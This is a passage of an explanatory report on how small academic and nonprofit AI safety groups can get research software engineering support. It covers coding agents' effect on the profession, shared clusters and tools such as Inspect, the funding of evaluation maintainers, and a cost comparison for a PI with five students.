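A small university group may be more exposed than a company to flawed AI-generated code. According to BSSw, which publishes advice on scientific software, the scientists who report the largest gains from AI tend to have less programming experience and to test and review their code less. They also accept larger pieces of generated code at once. Employers told MATS Research in interviews that senior engineers notice when an agent has designed something badly, while juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. A study by He and colleagues found similar gains in output among junior and senior engineers, but it measured output by counting pull requests, which doesn't show which ones will need rewriting.

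Agents can do some of the checking too. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But if agents triple the amount of new code and the error rate stays the same, catching a third of the errors still leaves twice as many as before.

### What research software engineers expect

Leaders of the RSE profession mostly expect to keep their jobs but do different work. Harwood (2026), who runs Manchester's RSE group, accepts in *Can an AI-Coding Agent Replace an RSE?* that an agent can replace an engineer for routine code, a first draft of a test or a throwaway prototype. Harwood doesn't think an agent can take responsibility for protecting sensitive data or for whether the code will make sense after a student leaves.

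Druskat, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Research Software Engineers in the Age of GenAI*, expect engineers to write less code and spend more time specifying what software should do and checking that it does so. *From writing software to ensuring it's written well* (2026), a talk from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, adds mentoring and shaping the agents that other people use. Engineers at the University of Washington have begun shaping such agents with plugins, described in *LLMoxie* (2026), that give coding agents the profession's practices for testing numerical code, writing documentation and making results reproducible.

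These people know the work well, but many have jobs that depend on the answer. Druskat's article and the Schmidt Sciences talk came out of the same March 2026 workshop in Edinburgh, so their agreement isn't independent. The Research Software Alliance, which helped lead the workshop, says it selected the 37 participants to represent early adopters and supporters of AI tools.

The profession as a whole is more divided. Spychala and colleagues describe engineers who fear losing their jobs and others who worry that beginners will never learn to program properly, but conclude that engineers can't ignore the tools. Agents haven't shrunk Princeton's group so far, as it had 37 full-time-equivalent posts in May 2026, but universities are slow to change their staffing.

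Harwood also expects that agents will always produce some plausible but fragile code. That seems too confident, since many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Maintenance isn't obviously safe from automation either. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

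### Which tasks might remain?

The table shows roughly how the work is divided as of 2026. The last column is partly a guess about what will stay difficult.

| Task | What agents can do | What may still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | Most of it, where people use agents heavily | Deciding what the experiment should measure |
| Running jobs and repairing servers | Find and fix many faults | Setting budgets and answering for the cluster |
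| Checking results | List possible flaws | Recognising the flaw that invalidates the result |
| Security | Look for weaknesses in new code | Deciding what the agents themselves may access |
| Maintenance | Fix large numbers of known bugs | Choosing which tools to keep, and keeping results comparable |

Kirgis and colleagues encountered the difficulty with checking. Their agents asked other AI systems to review the papers, and those reviews raised many of the problems that the human graders later considered fatal. But the reviews listed these problems among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

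Security work could grow because agents need access to computers and online services. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a virtual machine, the open web and an email account. A safety group that gave agents the same access on a cluster holding sensitive data would want someone who understood the risks.

Automation has affected technical staff differently across older sciences. The Sanger Centre still needed its finishers after robots took over much of the production work, while particle physics stopped needing people to scan film. Coding agents weaken the precedent for hiring people mainly to write code, but for now they strengthen the precedent for employing people who, like the finishers, can tell when a machine's output is wrong.

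### How would we know that the need had gone?

Fewer job adverts for engineers wouldn't be enough to show that AI agents had reduced the need for them, because a fall in funding would have the same effect. Better papers from agents wouldn't be enough either. If the original authors in a future version of Kirgis and colleagues' experiment accepted an agent's paper, that would be at least as worrying for scientists as for engineers, and it wouldn't show whether anyone could run the code two years later.

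A more direct test would be to plant errors in an evaluation tool, such as a change in how it counts refusals, and give the tool to similar groups. All of them would have coding agents, but only some would have an engineer. If the groups without an engineer found as many of the errors as the others, and took no longer, they probably wouldn't need one to check their tools.

A test of maintenance would have a new student, with only an agent to help, try to reproduce a former student's results a year later, after the models and software libraries had changed. For security, someone could compare how often groups with and without an engineer left credentials or private data exposed.

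The results of such tests would go out of date quickly. The data in He et al. end in April 2026, and Kirgis et al. already plan to repeat their work on more papers with newer models. A university deciding whether to create a permanent post would need to run them more than once and check whether the gap between groups with and without an engineer was closing.

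## How could an academic or nonprofit safety group get engineering support?

A PI who needs an engineer before the results of such tests are in has six main options. She can hire an engineer, buy part of an engineer's time from her university, or share a team with other safety organisations. She can also rely on tools and clusters that someone else maintains, pay a specialist firm, or use open-source tools whose maintainers are funded by grants. The group sizes in the table are rough judgements, based partly on the budget later in this section.

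| Arrangement | Smallest group it suits | Cost to the group | Main way it fails | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring one engineer | One with about 0.8 FTE of steady work | A full salary | She leaves, or the grant ends | Engineers whom a single laboratory employs |
| Buying time from a university's engineers | One that needs a day a week | A daily rate | Nobody free knows machine learning | The shared groups at UCL and Manchester |
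| Sharing a team among safety organisations | Several that need two or more engineers between them | A share of salaries and management | Everyone needs help in the same month | Nikhef's workshops, which serve several universities |
| Central tools and clusters | One student | Often nothing | The host changes its rules or priorities | CERN's accelerators |
| A specialist firm | Any group with a well-defined job | A fee, perhaps with tax | The knowledge leaves with the contractor | Bioinformatics core facilities |
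| Grants to maintainers | One student | Nothing directly | The grant runs out | The volunteers of nf-core |

### Hiring an engineer

An engineer on the group's own payroll can switch tasks as soon as the research changes, but has no engineering colleagues if the group is small. FAR.AI divides its technical staff into "research pods", which stay together while their projects change. It also promises code review, pair programming and regular one-to-one meetings in its *Research Engineer* posting. A PI with one engineer can easily offer the meetings, but has only students to review the engineer's code.

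The cost depends heavily on where the group is and whom it wants to hire. In autumn 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £57,000 to £62,000 for a permanent research engineer in Cheltenham. That is far below the range in the Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer* posting, though that job is in San Francisco and also requires published research. A British university group would probably compete with employers like the Turing for engineers.

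A group can also borrow an engineer from another employer, which is called a secondment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has advertised for people who could stay at least six months and was open to secondments (AI Safety Institute's *Senior Research Engineer*). A group that uses a secondment has no permanent post to fund when its money runs out. But Princeton's engineers contributed much more after a year or two with the same researchers, so six months may be too short for anything except a single tool.

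### Engineers who belong to the university

A PI whose university has a shared engineering group can buy its engineers' time by the day or ask for an embedded engineer. At Princeton, according to Cosden and colleagues, the central group manages the engineers, but the PI they work with decides what they do. The group has four directors of various ranks for 36 engineers. A PI who employs her own engineer has to manage that engineer herself.

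General RSE groups may not have anyone who can train a language model across many GPUs, but some universities have AI institutes whose engineers can. Harvard's Kempner Institute (2024) planned one of the largest academic AI clusters in the world, with a team of research software engineers and other staff who know machine learning. Its guidelines have rules for access to the engineers as well as the machines, so access to one may not include access to the other.

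The institute also holds a competition for Harvard academics to use up to 64 GPUs on its cluster for up to 30 days (Harvard Gazette's *Kempner Institute announces 2026 Accelerator Awards request for proposals*). That is at most about 46,000 GPU-hours, which is plenty for one large experiment but wouldn't help a group keep its evaluation tool working for the rest of the year.

Stanford's arrangement is closer to an ordinary computing service. The computer science department's IT staff run a cluster of 40 GPUs in five machines for the university's institute for human-centred AI, HAI. Researchers who have trouble send a request to the department's support site, according to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*. The IT staff can presumably repair a broken machine, but students probably still have to debug their own training code.

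A central team can also change direction for reasons unrelated to its users. The Turing's advertised post was in a research engineering team that works closely with Britain's national security agencies and related partners. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommends that the whole institute have a single mission, with national resilience, security and defence at its core. Some AI safety research fits that mission, but the institute's engineers might no longer have time for a university group that studies whether chatbots deceive their users.

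### One team for several safety organisations

Small safety groups could set up their own shared engineering team. One nonprofit might employ three engineers and a part-time manager, and five or six research groups might each pay for a fixed number of days of the engineers' time a month. The engineers would all know machine learning, and if one left, the groups could still ask the others for help.

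Shared conference deadlines would undo much of the saving from a pool. The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* warns cluster users that reserving GPUs may be difficult or impossible in the weeks before conference deadlines. Engineers' time would probably run short in the same weeks. The team could reduce the problem by including some members that don't publish at conferences, such as organisations that test models for governments.

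Members would also have to agree on confidentiality. An engineer who works for several groups sees unpublished results from all of them, and perhaps details of a company's model that one group has promised not to share.

### Clusters that outsiders can use

The Center for AI Safety gives researchers free access to a cluster of 256 GPUs and employs a dedicated team to support them (Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*). Users have included academics at Berkeley, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. For a PI with no technical staff, the support may be as valuable as the hardware.

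Much of the staff's work goes unnoticed unless something goes wrong. They answer questions on a help channel, set up shared folders and decide who needs extra storage. They also keep one shared copy of each popular public model, so that students don't each download their own. If a student needs a model that isn't there, the staff typically deal with the request within 24 hours, and they delete models that nobody has used for 60 days (Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*). A scheduling program ranks waiting jobs by their size, their time in the queue and the group's past use of the cluster.

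The Center for AI Safety's cluster is open to new outside applicants only if they have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. The PI has to get each project approved in advance and must contact an administrator to get access for her students (Center for AI Safety's *Getting Started*). Someone in the group still has to write the code for the experiment.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) offers narrower support, for safety research that looks inside a model to see how it computes an answer. The largest models with public weights are too big for most university machines, so NDIF runs such models and gives researchers free remote access to their internal workings.

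NDIF needs only a few engineers to run its service. The team, at Northeastern University in Boston, has a principal software engineer, two research software engineers and a technical outreach manager. Five academics lead the project. The NSF, the US government's main funder of basic science, gave Northeastern $9 million for it. NDIF's engineers can concentrate on software because the hardware belongs to NCSA, the supercomputing centre in Illinois. NCSA expected its AI cluster to play a pivotal role in the project (NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*).

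NDIF is the closest thing in AI safety to CERN's arrangement, but it depends on a grant instead of annual contributions from governments. It also can't offer AI companies' most capable models.

### A shared evaluation tool

Inspect is an open-source program for testing AI models. It handles the parts of an evaluation that are the same every time, such as sending questions to a model and recording the answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released it in May 2024, when the program's lead developer, JJ Allaire, was a staff engineer there (Allaire (2024), in *Case Study*). AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Few university groups could afford to build a tool like this, but they can use Inspect for free.

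The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also published a playbook of the engineering practices it developed while evaluating leading models (*Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*). Students can learn from it how a professional team works, but they still have to do the engineering themselves.

Adopting someone else's tool takes time and means depending on its maintainers. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, spent three months deciding whether to switch to Inspect. It expected the move to take weeks and introduce new bugs, and it expected to wait longer for new features because the maintainers might have other priorities (Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*). Apollo switched anyway, partly because so many other researchers already used Inspect. A group of five students has even more reason to switch, because it has less to move and could not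 maintain a comparable tool itself.

### Who keeps the tests working?

Inspect runs evaluations but includes few of its own. A separate library, Inspect Evals, had more than 90 by September 2025. AISI launched it with two nonprofits, Arcadia Impact in London and the Vector Institute in Toronto (Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*). Its history shows how a research organisation can contract out engineering and how precarious a maintainer's funding can be.

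*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers added published evaluations to an open-source library. They worked in five-week cohorts, with one project manager supervising five to ten engineers. Each volunteer wrote a plan, rebuilt the evaluation and had a colleague check it. The engineers then ran a leading model on it and compared the score with the published one. They had to investigate any difference of more than 5%, which occurred fairly often because researchers don't always publish the exact settings they used.

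Running a whole evaluation can be expensive, so contributors often checked only a random sample that cost at most $100 or covered 10–20% of the questions. If a model gets 60% right on a sample of 100 questions, the margin of error is almost ten percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096), so a sample that small can't reliably show whether a new version is within 5% of the original.

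Evaluations can also stop working after someone has added them. Some failed completely when a widely used Hugging Face software library moved to version 4.0.0. Others can start to behave differently without anyone noticing, as Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* explains. A tool that quietly changes how it counts refusals poses the same danger, but a fault in a shared library affects everyone who uses it. Abbas and colleagues themselves warn that such a library could become a single point of failure.

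AISI contracted Arcadia Impact to do this maintenance from January 2025. Arcadia asked to increase its capacity from 1.5 FTE to 3 that autumn. But AISI's budget was tight, and a new requirement to include value-added tax took 20% of the contract, so the £53,000 that Arcadia expected for September to November would pay for only 1.2 FTE.

Users would have noticed the difference quickly. Arcadia had promised a first response to proposed changes within three days. It calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time, presumably per week, to keep this and similar promises 80% of the time, but it was going to have fewer than 45. Most work on reviews and bugs would have stopped if it had cut its engineers further.

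Arcadia got the $50,000 it asked for on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects. That raised its three-month budget to £90,000, enough for about three full-time equivalents spread over six people. Only one was due to work a 40-hour week. Another had a job at a bank, and a third was finishing a degree. Part-time work makes a small budget go further, but part-time staff have other obligations when something breaks.

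AISI, METR and others were using a library whose maintainers had to raise money from individuals to get through the autumn. One donor, Apollo Research co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, gave $10,000 but thought a large funder should be paying hundreds of thousands or millions.

Individual maintainers can be in an even weaker position. One developer received funding for a single month of full-time work on Inspect and related tools, and wrote new features, documentation and examples, some of which another organisation, Meridian Labs, built on. In the progress report, the developer asks for another 10,000 for the following month while looking for something longer (Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*). At that rate a year would cost 120,000, which is a reasonable price for an engineer, but few experienced engineers would accept a job that might end every month.

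By 2026 a London nonprofit called Generality Labs maintained the library, which had stopped accepting code from the general public. Anyone can report a fault and upload records that show it, but only contributors whom the maintainers have approved can submit a correction (UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026)). People can still list evaluations that they host themselves. The restriction may have been meant to save reviewers' time, which was already scarce in 2025. A student who needs a correction urgently can make it in her own copy, but her group then has to maintain that copy.

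### A budget for a PI with five students

Suppose a British principal investigator has five doctoral students and a two-year grant. The group needs about half of a full-time engineer, mostly to maintain training code and an evaluation tool. Without one, each student loses half a day a week to that work.

The table gives the cost of three ways to get engineering support. The calculations use 220 working days a year, so a half-time engineer works 220 days over two years.

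| Arrangement | Sourced figure | Assumed | Two-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire one full-time engineer | £59,500 salary, the middle of the Alan Turing Institute range | Pension and employer's taxes add 30% | £154,700 |
| Buy half an engineer's time from the university | £450 a day, Imperial College London's rate | The PI's university charges the same | £99,000 |
| Contract the work out | £120,000 per FTE a year, from Arcadia Impact's £90,000 for 3 FTE over three months | A small job costs the same per day, plus 20% VAT | £144,000 |

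At Sheffield's rate, buying half an engineer's time from the university would cost about £84,000, which is the cheapest option because the PI pays only for the time she needs. At the King's College London rates, which cover more of the cost of running the lab, it would cost between £182,000 and £216,000, and hiring an engineer would be cheaper even if they had nothing to do for half the week.

The full-time engineer costs as much as 344 days at Imperial's rate, or 0.78 FTE over two years. A group that needs less engineering than that should buy days, and one that needs more should consider hiring. If the amount of engineering per student stays the same, the break-even point is about eight students.

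The answer would be different at San Francisco salaries. The middle of the Center for AI Safety's salary range is $170,000, or about £126,000 at the exchange rate that Arcadia's figures imply. With the same 30% added, two years would cost about £327,000, while a full-time engineer from a group like Imperial's would cost the PI £198,000. This comparison assumes that the university group can recruit someone equally good at its normal pay, which is doubtful for the most specialised machine-learning work.

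Hiring would be much more attractive if a second PI with similar needs shared the engineer. Each would pay about £77,000, less than either would pay at Sheffield's rate. They would have to agree in advance who gets the engineer's time before a deadline, and who pays if one of them loses a grant.

Free tools and clusters reduce the cost of engineering support but don't eliminate it. If using Inspect and a well-supported cluster cut the group's need from 0.5 FTE to 0.3, the cost at Imperial's rate would fall by about £40,000, to £59,400. The remaining work would be tasks that no outsider could do for the group, such as changing its training code when the research question changes.

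The table leaves out some differences that are hard to estimate. A university may add overheads to the salary of an engineer it hires for the PI, while a daily rate may already include some of them. Hiring also takes time, and if the engineer starts six months into the grant, the PI saves about £39,000 in salary but her students do the work themselves for a quarter of the project. A contractor needs a precise specification, which is difficult to write for software that changes every week, so contracting looks best for a job with a clear end, such as moving an old evaluation to Inspect.

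For this PI, an engineer's availability matters more than deep specialization in one area, so the sensible first step is to ask whether the university's research software engineering group has someone who knows machine learning and can stay with the project for the full two years.

### What will funders pay for?

A permanent engineer needs a salary after the grant ends, while maintaining old tools, and between projects. Funders' rules on these differ, so a PI should ask about all three before promising anyone a job. Existing arrangements show who has paid for each so far.

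The employer usually bears the financial risk when a grant ends. Cosden and colleagues report that when Princeton raised engineers' salaries to match the market, it in some cases had to contribute central funds and change how it shared costs, especially for engineers on research grants.

Long-term core funding makes permanent posts easier to offer but doesn't guarantee them. EPSRC awarded the Turing £100 million over five years, but the institute still told around 50 of its more than 400 employees that they were at risk of redundancy (Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*). It later advertised for a permanent research engineer, which shows that an organisation can cut some jobs and create others depending on what its main funder wants.

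Public funders have paid to maintain tools that many people use. The NSF pays for NDIF, and AISI paid Arcadia to maintain a library that other organisations also use. American researchers can apply to several NSF programmes for research software and computing. A meeting of their grant-holders had 286 attendees, representing 292 awards (*NSF CSSI-CyberTraining-SCIPE PI Meeting* (2025)). These programmes cover all the sciences, so a tool that only five students use is unlikely to be funded. A PI with such a tool would do better to include a few days of maintenance a month in her main research grant.

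Engineers' time between projects is the hardest to fund, because a research grant normally pays only for work on the project it describes. Private donors can be more flexible. Arcadia's $50,000 was explicitly bridge funding to keep the team together while it looked for other sources. A university group could ask a donor for the same thing, but Arcadia had a stronger case because its users included government testers.

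Some funders could help more by giving grantees access to engineering support than by adding money to a grant. Schmidt Sciences' AI safety grants already make researchers eligible to use the Center for AI Safety's cluster and its support team. A funder with twenty safety grants could pay for a few engineers and let all twenty groups apply for their time. The funder would see the needs of all the groups, which no single PI can, and could keep the engineers employed when one project finished.

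### Would research software engineers suit AI safety?

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) has come close to adopting the RSE model under a different name. Its job advertisement described research engineers as people who build and maintain scientific software and connect software engineering with research. They might join one or more research teams while also working with a separate platform team. Their role is much like that of an embedded engineer at Princeton, although AISI is large enough to employ both research engineers and platform staff itself.

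BlueDot Impact's *I'm an experienced SWE* advises individual software engineers to find out why researchers avoid certain tools, ask maintainers what is missing, and build properly documented software that still works after an update. This is good advice, but it doesn't address who would pay the engineers to keep doing this work.

The main objection to separate research software engineer (RSE) positions is that they might divide engineers from researchers, which AI research has deliberately avoided. *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, an older recruitment post from Anthropic, says the company has "no hard distinction between researchers and engineers". In RSE positions, engineers at safety groups might lose authorship and influence that they have under a shared title. But a university can't solve this just by calling everyone a member of technical staff, because its promotion rules would still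 reward papers. An RSE position with a promise of authorship, like the one FAR.AI makes to its engineers, would protect them better.

Another objection is that the money would do more good if spent on shared tools. Three software engineers at NDIF can serve researchers across a country, while one engineer in a university group serves perhaps six people. This is a strong argument for funding shared tools first. But shared tools don't help a student whose own code is wrong, and somebody has to connect the tools to each new experiment.

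Any group that tests companies' models also has to consider its independence. One of the part-time engineers on Arcadia's 2025 team was also contracting with Anthropic, whose models people test with Inspect Evals. There is no sign that this caused a problem, and experienced engineers are so scarce that banning such work might leave a team without any. But a shared group would need to tell its members about outside contracts and keep engineers off tests of their other employers' models.

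Coding agents make a permanent post riskier than it was when British universities set up their RSE groups. If agents take over most of the maintenance within two years, a PI who buys an engineer's time by the day can buy less of it, while a PI who has hired an engineer permanently can't cut back unless the engineer can move to another group in the university.
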